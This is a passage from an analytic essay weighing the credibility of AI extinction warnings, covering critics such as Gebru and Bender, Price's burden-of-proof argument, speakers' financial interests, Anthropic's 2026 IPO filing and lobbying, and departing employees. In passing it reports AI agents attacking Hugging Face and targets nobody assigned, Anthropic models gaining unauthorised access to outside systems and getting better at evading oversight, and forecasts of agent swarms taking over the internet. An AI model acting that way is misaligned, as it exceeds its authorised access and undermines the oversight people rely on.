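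Historians can study the effects of technology over longer periods. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories gained little from electricity at first, because owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came decades later, after firms redesigned their buildings around small motors on individual machines. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor place AI among such technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, and contrast this view with treating AI as a separate species.

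### "Can a bridge decide to collapse?"

Gebru and Bender make two arguments against extinction warnings, one about blame and one about attention. People often conflate them, but the argument about blame is better.

In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, published in MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) reviewed a season of startling news, including the attack on Hugging Face, mathematical results from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Coxon's resignation. They argued that phrases such as "rogue model" advertise a product as superhuman and shift responsibility for what it does from the company to the product. Gebru had earlier told The Markup that people should describe any capabilities models have, because humanlike language lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems".

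In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quotes, she asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly, and nobody examines the bridge's ethics. She applied the same reasoning to Hugging Face in an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, which East Money (2026) republished under a headline about not letting "runaway models" excuse companies. By her account, OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit software flaws and then tested them without properly isolating the test environment, and the models did what they had been trained to do.

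Gebru is right about responsibility, and an alarmed builder ought to agree with her. The more dangerous a company's model is, the more negligent it is to let it reach the open internet. But the bridge comparison leaves out what alarmed people are worried about. A bridge doesn't act on its own, whereas OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Without excusing anyone, an engineer who wants to prevent the next incident has to find out how training produced that behaviour, as well as who left the network open.

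The argument about attention is that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from harms that have already happened. In the interview that East Money republished, Gebru lists the water that data centres use, the theft of writers' and artists' work, the effects of chatbots on children, and the release of unreliable systems for dangerous uses. She also gives the example of a US military patrol that nearly boarded an ordinary merchant ship because an AI system had wrongly reported nuclear material on it. An officer discovered the mistake at the last moment. Gebru thinks stories about a "machine god" persuade people to trust such systems when lives are at stake. That could be true, but she offers no evidence about what the officers on that patrol believed, and someone who had heard a lot about rogue AI might well have checked the report sooner.

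In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more anyway. This counts against the simplest version of the distraction argument. It doesn't settle how legislatures divide their time or foundations their money, and an hour or a dollar spent on one subject can't be spent on another. Bristow and colleagues note that some people on the safety side dispute whether their side has more resources.

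People also don't have to choose which danger to oppose. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, written for the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) drew two lessons from the summer's incidents: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who also used to work at Google, answered Gebru directly, arguing that someone can act against autonomous weapons now and still rank extinction as the greater danger. Turner is right that caring about one doesn't imply indifference to the other, but his argument doesn't settle which one a government should address if it can pass only one bill.

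This disagreement rests partly on another, about how much worse extinction is than any other disaster. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. By her account, he replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Anyone who reasons this way will give great weight to even a small chance of extinction. People who think first of those already dying from floods and famine will find his answer chilling, and no audit could show either side to be wrong.

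Green (2026), of the University of Michigan, goes further than Gebru and Bender in *Deconstructing AI Hype*. He sets aside whether the industry's claims are accurate and examines the political effects of hype. He argues that it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, speeds up the spread of AI and deprives the public of a say, and he recommends undermining the legitimacy of the people who promote it. These effects are a reasonable subject for research, but a true warning could have all of them, so Green's analysis can't show that a warning is false.

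### The people who control the technology

On the day the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, a philosopher, an AI educator and a computer scientist replied with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They accepted that progress in AI might be making it more likely that a future system would go rogue and wipe out humanity, but disputed that preventing this should take priority. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help is likely to be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. The history of technology suggested to them that the greatest risks come from people who use a technology to accumulate power and wealth, and they thought the industry leaders who signed the statement were best placed to do that. Rules aimed at future rogue systems might even make this worse, they argued, if those rules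 left the same few companies in charge.

This argument draws on how institutions use new tools, the subject impact scholars know best. It also holds under most changes in the technology. If AI becomes far more capable, whoever controls it becomes more powerful too, at least while someone still controls it.

Lazar and colleagues' argument about urgency has held up less well. They thought that most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They added that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should "immediately shut down their data centres" and hand everything over to governments. In 2026 Amodei wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. This is much closer to the second case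 than to the first, though it falls short of extinction. A reader who accepted the whole argument in 2023, and now believes Amodei's forecast, has a reason to demand far more drastic action than Amodei does. The argument depends on how soon AI could escape control, and Lazar and colleagues based their judgement of that on what they supposed the technologists believed.

They also wanted to ask whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for building godlike AI. Gebru similarly questions the idea of a slowdown. In the interview that East Money republished, she objects that "slowing down" assumes there is only one road and that the companies are driving along it too fast. She would like small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. She supports leaving time for thorough testing, but doubts that companies building giant models mean the same thing by a slowdown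 as she does.

### Organisations that change slowly

Narayanan's more recent work accepts much more of what builders say about the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of society's transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the models improve.

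Kapoor and colleagues chart the debate on two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential and the other for how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Even some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the models down, share this view. Other people see the bottlenecks clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. They think the sceptic is right about the trials but should go on to ask whether anyone could make trials faster without making them less safe.

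This is a useful corrective to forecasts that infer what will happen to hospitals or jobs directly from what a model can do, and the Danish figures fit it well. But organisational delays slow only those who are subject to them. A hospital needs time to approve a diagnostic system, train its staff and consider the risk of being sued. A criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's records faces none of these delays, and neither would an AI agent acting on its own. Slow organisations may even make the damage worse, because they take longer to repair their defences. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this objection by calling for a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which making models pursue the right goals is only one. They regard society's resilience as the most neglected.

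### What people exposed to a harm can see

Many impact scholars would add that it matters who asks the questions. Buolamwini has said that her research began when face-tracking software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. A light-skinned engineer could have used the same software for years without noticing a fault. Feminist philosophers such as Sandra Harding developed the general argument, called standpoint theory, that people whom an institution disadvantages are often better placed to see how it works than the people who run it.

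Amba Kak, who directed the AI Now Institute, made a related complaint in a 2023 Nature editorial, which the institute reproduces in part. She said that letters by tech-industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes the argument in moral terms in a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She says that low-wage workers, disabled people and people in countries on the edge of climate catastrophe are already at risk. In her view, waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that dangers to everyone else don't matter until then. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics of AI safety also complain that a group drawn largely from highly educated, affluent white men will overlook social problems it has never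 had to live with.

The argument works well for finding harms but helps much less with measuring or explaining them. Buolamwini learned from her mask that something was wrong with how one program handled one face, but it took 1,270 photographs to show how large a similar problem was in three other programs. Someone refused a loan by an automated system may not know whether the cause was race, postcode or a typing error. Exposure to a harm can also make people less aware of it because, as Bristow and colleagues mention, disadvantaged people can learn to lower their expectations. Defenders of standpoint theory usually allow for this, and say that people have to work towards a standpoint by comparing and analysing their experience, rather than getting one automatically from their social position.

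The argument hardly applies to extinction. Nobody has lived through it, and everyone would be exposed to it, so no group has special knowledge of the danger from having been harmed by it. People who have suffered from careless technology have good reason to doubt a company's assurances that it is in control. But their knowledge is about companies, and even an honest and careful company might lose control of a system it didn't understand.

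### When the next system differs in kind

The main objection to relying on impact scholars is that evidence about past and present systems may not apply to future ones. *Gender Shades* is a small example. By late 2018, the 20.8 percent error rate it reported for Microsoft was about fourteen times too high for the product then on sale. The audit had succeeded, and Microsoft had changed only how well its program did one narrow task. The larger worry is about systems that can do things their predecessors could not do at all, such as carrying out AI research or copying themselves between computers.

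Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. If so, we shouldn't assume that a face classifier and a language model will fail in similar ways just because both are called "AI". The same caution applies to reassurances about AI. A chatbot's invented facts are weak evidence about a system that checks its answers with a proof assistant, and forty years of slow electrification are weak evidence about a technology that could help design its own successor.

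Deciding whether a new system differs in kind requires knowing how it works or testing what it can do. In the interview that East Money republished, Gebru argues on technical grounds that developers have added many things to language models since GPT-3 without changing the underlying mechanism, and that the models still repeat language without understanding it. She has the training to argue this, but her evidence about biased outputs or exploited workers doesn't address the question. In September, Gebru and Bender wrote that experts had found the companies' mathematical results less novel than they looked. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an unreleased version of Claude had produced by November is harder to reconcile with her argument.

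In the same interview she says she gives no credence to claims from anyone coming out of the AI companies, because a scholar would publish the data and code and let others check them. This standard is sensible for a product on sale, but it rules out nearly all the evidence about unreleased models, because the companies control access to them. She can fairly conclude that the claims remain unproven, but not that they are false.

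Kapoor and colleagues respond to the objection by doing the technical work themselves. They say many forecasts of explosive progress depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and they test for it. They argue that most existing tests favour tasks where a computer can easily check success, and that a "growing chasm" separates AI's results on those tasks from its results on open-ended work. When frontier agents tried to conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. This is a good design for sceptics because they commit in advance to what would change their minds, but a rejected paper shows only what those agents could do with that set-up.

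The same objection weakens the forecasts of alarmed researchers, whose experience is also with current models.

### *Nature* and the burden of proof

When the evidence is this thin, a lot depends on who bears the burden of proof. In 2023 Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The extract that the AI Now Institute reproduces gives two reasons. The image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which attracts investment to tech firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Both reasons concern the effects of talking about doomsday, not how likely it is.

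Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied that the editors had forgotten a basic rule of safety. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency room admits many people with harmless chest pain to miss as few heart attacks as possible. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. The burden of proof in the AI debate is therefore unequal, because those who want to set extinction aside must show that it is vanishingly unlikely, and those who want others to take it seriously need only show that it isn't.

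Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster rockets, had warned the day before that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials were openly disdainful, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he estimates at one serious accident in 10 million flights.

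A little arithmetic shows what the rule does and doesn't require. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and a precaution would remove a fraction *r* of the risk at a cost *C*, in the same units as *L*. On average the precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is eight billion lives, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk but does as much harm as 8,000 deaths is worth taking when *p* is above one in 100,000. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent is ten thousand times that, so someone who thought he had exaggerated the danger a thousandfold could still support the precaution.

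Price considers the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI catastrophe. He answers that engineers had no large statistical trials for the shuttle's seals either, and that people who can't avoid a decision have to work with experts' rough judgements. A second objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could block any activity by imagining a terrible enough outcome. He accepts this in principle but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on estimates that critics distrust, but critics need more than distrust to show that *p* is as low as one in 100,000. Gebru told Duran that when reporters ask how she knows that magical machine gods don't exist, she replies that she isn't the person they should be asking. Scientists normally expect whoever makes an extraordinary claim to prove it, but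 NASA's managers applied roughly the same rule to engineers on a question of safety.

The better reply to Price concerns *r* and *C*. A patient with harmless chest pain loses a night to a hospital stay, but a mistaken AI policy could leave a handful of companies with lasting control over an important technology, as Lazar and colleagues feared. A measure that sounds prudent might also do very little to keep AI under control. The low bar therefore supports investigating the risk and refusing to mock people who raise it, but it doesn't show that a pause, a licensing system or any other measure is worth the harm it could do. To judge that, a government would need to know how licensing has affected competition in other industries, who would lose work or access to services, and whether regulators could enforce the rules. An economist or a legal scholar is likely to know more about those questions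 than Hubinger does.

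## How much should a speaker's interests count against a warning?

Someone can know a subject well and still have a reason to misreport it. An interest is anything a speaker gains or loses by being believed, including money, reputation and status. Hubinger works for a company that sells AI, Huang runs one that sells the chips AI runs on, and many of their critics depend on grants, donations or book sales. Almost everyone in this dispute has an interest, so pointing one out isn't enough. A listener needs to know how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false.

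### Advertising, distraction and regulatory capture

Suspicious commentators attribute three different motives to AI companies that warn about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists them separately in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which is useful because each motive would lead the companies to behave differently.

One possible motive for a company's warning is advertising. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and customers may conclude that it can easily handle their routine work. Gebru and Bender suspect this motive when they object to phrases such as "rogue model". If they are right, we would expect companies to stress dangers that make their models look powerful, keep quiet about faults that make them look unreliable, and give their strongest warnings when customers and investors are listening.

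Gebru also alleges that such warnings distract from present harms. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, makes a similar complaint, but he mostly blames the press, and he wants people to notice that American regulators no longer function. If companies meant to distract the public, they would say little about the harms they already cause.

That description doesn't fit Amodei well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote at length about job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and proposed wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. Most of these harms are still forecasts, but he has also named bias and misinformation as current dangers of AI. He was less forthcoming about data centres. He thinks AI companies should absorb any rise in electricity prices, and Anthropic has pledged to do so, but he called public hostility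 to data centres largely "a symbol or outlet" for wider economic anxieties. People who live near one may disagree, so he may be playing down particular harms, but he doesn't use the risk of extinction to crowd out every other subject.

Regulatory capture is the most common charge. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. When a US senator expressed concern, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). LeCun thought the aim was to get rid of open-source models, which anyone can download and run. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). From the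 left, Stoller (2026, *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*) argues that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how governments control it. We should expect a company seeking regulatory capture to favour rules that burden its smaller rivals more than itself, and to resist rules that fall mainly on itself.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander considers all three stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be terrible business.

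To show what outside experts think, he cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10 percent or more. He also cites Hinton and Bengio, and writes that neither "was affiliated with a major AI company". But a few lines earlier he says that Hinton quit Google in 2023. Hinton had worked there for about ten years, so the statement is true of him only since he left. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is a better example of an outside expert.

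The argument still holds despite the mistake. If people with no AI to sell share the companies' opinion, that opinion can't exist mainly because it helps the companies sell AI. A company could still have adopted an honest academic worry because it was useful, but a listener who suspects this can listen to the academics instead, without having to work out the company's motives.

Alexander's best evidence concerns Amodei. A 62-page record dated 27 October 2013 shows him debating strategy on the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in technology. By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested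 OpenAI might avert an arms race by building a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

The 2013 record is hard to reconcile with the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude. The 2017 evidence is a little weaker, because he already worked for an AI company, but his proposal didn't appeal to the man responsible for beating competitors. The proposal also resembles the one he made in September 2026, when he wanted companies to agree on common limits before governments did. Still, a man can sincerely hold a belief for 13 years and let his company's interests influence when he mentions it and which remedies he prefers. He also has more to lose by changing his mind than he did in 2013, because he has built a company around the belief.

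Sincerity doesn't make Hinton right, either. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the insiders believe their warnings and aren't merely marketing, but sees no reason why anyone else should therefore believe them. Hinton himself told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of extinction seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*).

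The claim that the warnings are bad for business is harder to judge. On the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei had turned the public against AI, which had fed opposition to data centres and made business difficult for AI companies. That supports Alexander, but Sacks, who thinks the warnings serve Anthropic, could also be right, because a favourable rule might help Anthropic alone even though public hostility hurts every AI company. Executives also sometimes pursue bad plans, so a plot could exist even if it was bad for business.

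### A warning that pays and a warning that costs

Courts and historians give extra weight to statements that damage the person who makes them. A warning against interest, which harms the speaker if people believe it, deserves extra weight for the same reason. A likelihood ratio measures that weight. It is how many times more probable the warning is if its claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI poses a serious danger, and then a company warns of it. A company that gains by warning might do so with probability 0.9 when the danger is serious and 0.6 when it isn't, which gives a ratio of 1.5. A company that loses by warning will often keep quiet even about a real danger, so the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.05, and the ratio is 8. The listener turns 20 percent into odds (0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25), multiplies by the ratio and turns the result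 back into a probability:

0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and 0.375 / 1.375 = 27%

0.25 × 8 = 2, and 2 / 3 = 67%

It may be easier to picture 1,000 cases, in 200 of which the danger is serious.

| Company | Warnings when the danger is serious (200 cases) | Warnings when it isn't (800 cases) | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Loses by warning | 80 | 40 | 67% |
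| Equally likely to be either kind | 130 | 260 | 33% |

The bottom row describes a listener who can't tell which kind of company is speaking. The answer is 33 percent, much closer to 27 than to 67, because companies that gain by warning do it much more often, which makes a warning itself a sign that the company is one of them. A listener who knows nothing about a company's interests should therefore be almost as sceptical of its warning as if the company were certain to profit, so good information about those interests is very useful.

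Silence is informative too. If a company that would gain by warning says nothing, the listener's estimate falls from 20 percent to 6 percent. If a company that would lose by warning says nothing, the estimate falls only to 14 percent, because such a company usually keeps quiet anyway.

The method gives too high an estimate if the listener counts one warning several times. In September 2026 Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown within days. Someone who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each of the four men would raise a 20 percent probability to 56 percent. But the four run competing companies with similar interests, and three of them were responding to the fourth, so together they provide much less evidence than four people who had reached the same view separately.

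Sacks and Alexander could both accept this arithmetic. They disagree about whether Anthropic and its rivals gain or lose by warning, and some evidence supports each side.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its prospectus, published on 26 October, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The chapter on risks has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, as *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) notes. Anthropic disclosed there that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It also admitted that its models were getting better at evading oversight.

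A company that lists its shares has to describe its risks, including some that an advertiser would probably leave out, and American investors can sue if it omits an important one. Once Hubinger had said in public that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone, Anthropic's lawyers could hardly leave extinction out. They would have included it whether or not the danger was serious, so its presence is almost no evidence either way.

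The tone of the prospectus is more revealing, because the lawyers had more choice about it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who is himself alarmed about AI, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He thought it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This counts against the advertising theory, because Anthropic was about to ask investors for more money than any company had ever raised in a share offering, and it had good reason to talk more about extinction if that attracted buyers. It counts less against the capture theory, since a company seeking favourable rules needs to frighten legislators, not investors.

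The prospectus also contains the best evidence that issuing warnings harms Anthropic. The company wrote that its positions on AI safety had attracted criticism from influential politicians. It listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. President Trump had already attacked Amodei online in September. But listing these risks doesn't show how likely or serious they are. And Anthropic's biggest fight with the government began over its refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, not over its warnings. That refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept harm to itself for a principle, but not that warning about extinction does it much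 harm.

Investors didn't seem to mind any of this. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They ended the day just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

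So a company can warn about AI for years and still have enormous commercial success, but it's hard to tell whether the warnings contributed to it. Anthropic's revenue had been growing very fast, which is reason enough to buy the shares, and nobody can observe what an otherwise identical company would be worth if it had given no warnings. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, and they may have done so. The share price also doesn't show how likely buyers think human extinction is, since anyone who expected it would have no safer place to put the money.

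Investors also have limited power to stop Anthropic warning people. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake can appoint most of the board. This makes it more plausible that Amodei would say something that hurt the share price. But he has spoken of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good ordinary governance body than one designed for AI safety.

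### The rules Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic's requests to legislators are a more direct test of the capture theory. In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing by an outside body for any model trained above a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Anthropic had already supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make AI developers disclose more about safety. In August Amodei wrote that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, citing exemptions for firms with low revenue or low spending on training.

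Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argues against these proposals in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He says that only rich companies, not a ten-person start-up, could afford the tests. But a ten-person start-up doesn't train models anywhere near the frontier, so a high threshold would exempt it. His objection would become stronger if legislators never updated the threshold, because computing power gets cheaper and smaller firms would eventually exceed it.

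Miller and LeCun have a stronger case on open-source models. Anthropic can withdraw a faulty model from its servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A careful regulator would therefore be stricter with open models even under a rule that treated everyone alike, and Anthropic would lose some of its cheapest competitors. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models. He also supports limits on exporting advanced chips, which certainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals, though they may also be good for national security.

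The call for a slowdown is ambiguous in another way. In most industries, competitors who agreed to improve their products more slowly would soon hear from the antitrust authorities. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Slowing down alone would be a very costly signal, and Anthropic hasn't sent it. He also thinks its models had a rough patch against OpenAI's over the summer, and a company that has slipped behind has the most to gain if everyone slows down. (Altman agreed to the idea at once, though, and by that reasoning he had the most to lose.)

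Regulation can also favour large companies without anyone intending it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI more consolidated and less transparent. If that is true, it is a good objection to those decisions, even if the fear is sincere. Kahn answers that plenty of regulated industries remain competitive. San Francisco, for example, has more than 3,000 restaurants, although he admits that big chains find it easier to comply with the rules. Frontier AI already has far fewer competitors because training is so expensive, so a testing rule might add little to the existing concentration.

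Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into either row of the table. It has asked for a government veto over its own next model, which a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to do. Its positions on open models and chip exports serve its interests very well, so they deserve more suspicion than its statement that AI models are dangerous.

### People who reassure, and what they sell

The same test applies to people who say there is little to fear. Huang calls the worries "made up", but in September he wrote that "AGI has arrived", according to Shultz (2026) in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people can. A chip company does best when its customers think AI is both very powerful and perfectly safe, and Huang tells them both things. Suppose he would reassure the public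 with probability 0.95 if the danger weren't serious and 0.8 if it were. His reassurance would then lower the listener's estimate of the chance of serious danger only from 20 percent to 17 percent.

Alexander mentions in brackets that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". This insinuates a motive, which the rest of Alexander's essay attacks others for doing. LeCun passes the test that Alexander applies to Amodei, because he declined to sign the extinction statement in 2023, before he had a company. He then worked for Meta, which released open models and stood to lose from restrictions on them, so he had an interest even at that time. But he has kept his views since leaving Meta, which suggests that he believes them.

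Both sides of the political campaign over AI regulation also have financial backers. Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to a political group that favours regulation, and Rogelberg reports that investors in OpenAI back groups on the opposite side, even though Altman has signed warnings about AI. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the idea that AI warnings are a "psyop". He concedes that many groups warning about AI are also well funded, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

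### Grants, donors and reputations

Impact scholars have much less money at stake than Anthropic does, but a small grant can be somebody's whole salary. Bender has a book to sell about the AI "con", and Gebru runs a research institute that depends on donors. Bode's attack on the doomsday panic opens with a request for paid subscriptions. None of this is improper, but someone with a following as a critic of AI hype would lose readers and be embarrassed if they announced that the hype was justified. Scholars can also have interests that pull the other way, since some take money from technology companies or hope to work for them.

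Statements against interest are therefore as valuable from critics as from companies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil*, so readers would not expect them to call advanced AI transformative, but they do. Shultz, who is normally very sceptical of AI, conceded in September that its part in solving a famous mathematical problem made him waver. Amodei made a comparable concession in August, writing that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

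AI safety groups have more complicated interests. A group that exists to prevent catastrophe would lose its purpose if it decided that catastrophe was very unlikely, so its staff have a reason to stay alarmed. But they also have reasons to be polite to AI companies. In *Akash's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Akash writes that many people in AI safety hope to work at one of these companies and think they would lose the chance if they became known as critics. He adds that much of the field's money comes from the companies and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that he thinks has mostly backed strategies that suit the companies. He says that only people who have given up on working at the companies criticise them strongly.

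Some of the donors have invested in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, have given a great deal to AI safety and put money into Anthropic. Tallinn described his policy in a discussion on the forum LessWrong (*These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*) as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He said that prominent founders could easily raise the money elsewhere, but accepted that it was fair to criticise him for investing in something he feared.

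These interests make some statements by safety researchers more credible than others. A researcher who depends on such donors risks little by saying that AI in general is dangerous, because the donors already agree. But the same researcher could lose a job or a grant by saying that a particular company's safety work is inadequate, so listeners should give that statement more weight.

### When a motive is a bad argument

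In the numerical example, even the company that profited by warning raised the listener's estimate, from 20 to 27 percent. Its warning would lower the estimate only if the company were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was one, and hardly anyone alleges that. So arguing that a warning is false because the speaker profits from it is a fallacy, which logicians call a circumstantial ad hominem. Samrat X and Sharma avoid it by describing a camp of people who think both that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

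A speaker's motive matters when they ask people to take something on trust. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its tests of unreleased models, so it matters whether Anthropic gains by describing them as dangerous. Once other people can check the evidence, the motive stops mattering. In his reply to the senator, LeCun said that the studies were "dubious" and that the researchers wanted to scare people into regulating open models. Security experts could check whether the studies were dubious by examining the attack, and proof of the researchers' motive wouldn't make the studies any worse.

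A speaker's motives also suggest what they may have left out, since an interested speaker can mislead without saying anything false. A company that wants customers to trust it may publish only the tests its model passed. A campaigner may describe the worst case of a harm and never mention how often it happens. A listener should ask for the missing information before deciding whether to believe either one.

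*Deconstructing AI Hype*, which Green wrote with Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang, gives motives and power a much larger role. It defines hype as speculative stories that portray AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. Green and his co-authors object to hype whether or not it is accurate, so they reject the usual remedy of teaching people enough about AI to recognise false claims. They would rather contest the legitimacy of the people who spread hype, build collective power to pursue other kinds of AI, and learn from movements that already do this.

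Treating AI executives as illegitimate makes sense as political strategy, since residents can oppose a data centre without proving that the models inside it are overrated. But it is a poor way to decide what to believe. Someone who does it will ignore executives when they exaggerate, and also when they correctly report that a model has escaped from a test.

People with the opposite politics can use the same tactic. Johnston describes accounts on X that attack former employees and organisations for warning about AI, and accuse them of running a paid campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Green could answer that he wants people to challenge a powerful industry, whereas these accounts attack individuals. But the people behind the accounts also say they are standing up to a rich and powerful lobby.

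## Is a warning more credible from someone who has left the industry?

Someone who resigns from an AI company before warning about it avoids much of the suspicion that falls on Amodei or Huang. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, interviewed Jacob Coxon the day after he announced that he had left Anthropic. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told her, adding that he had left before any of his promised shares vested, or became his to keep.

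He argues that a person with no shares in a company has less reason to exaggerate how powerful its models are. He also argues that a person who gives up shares to leave probably means what they say, because few people would give up that much money to lie.

### What giving up money can prove

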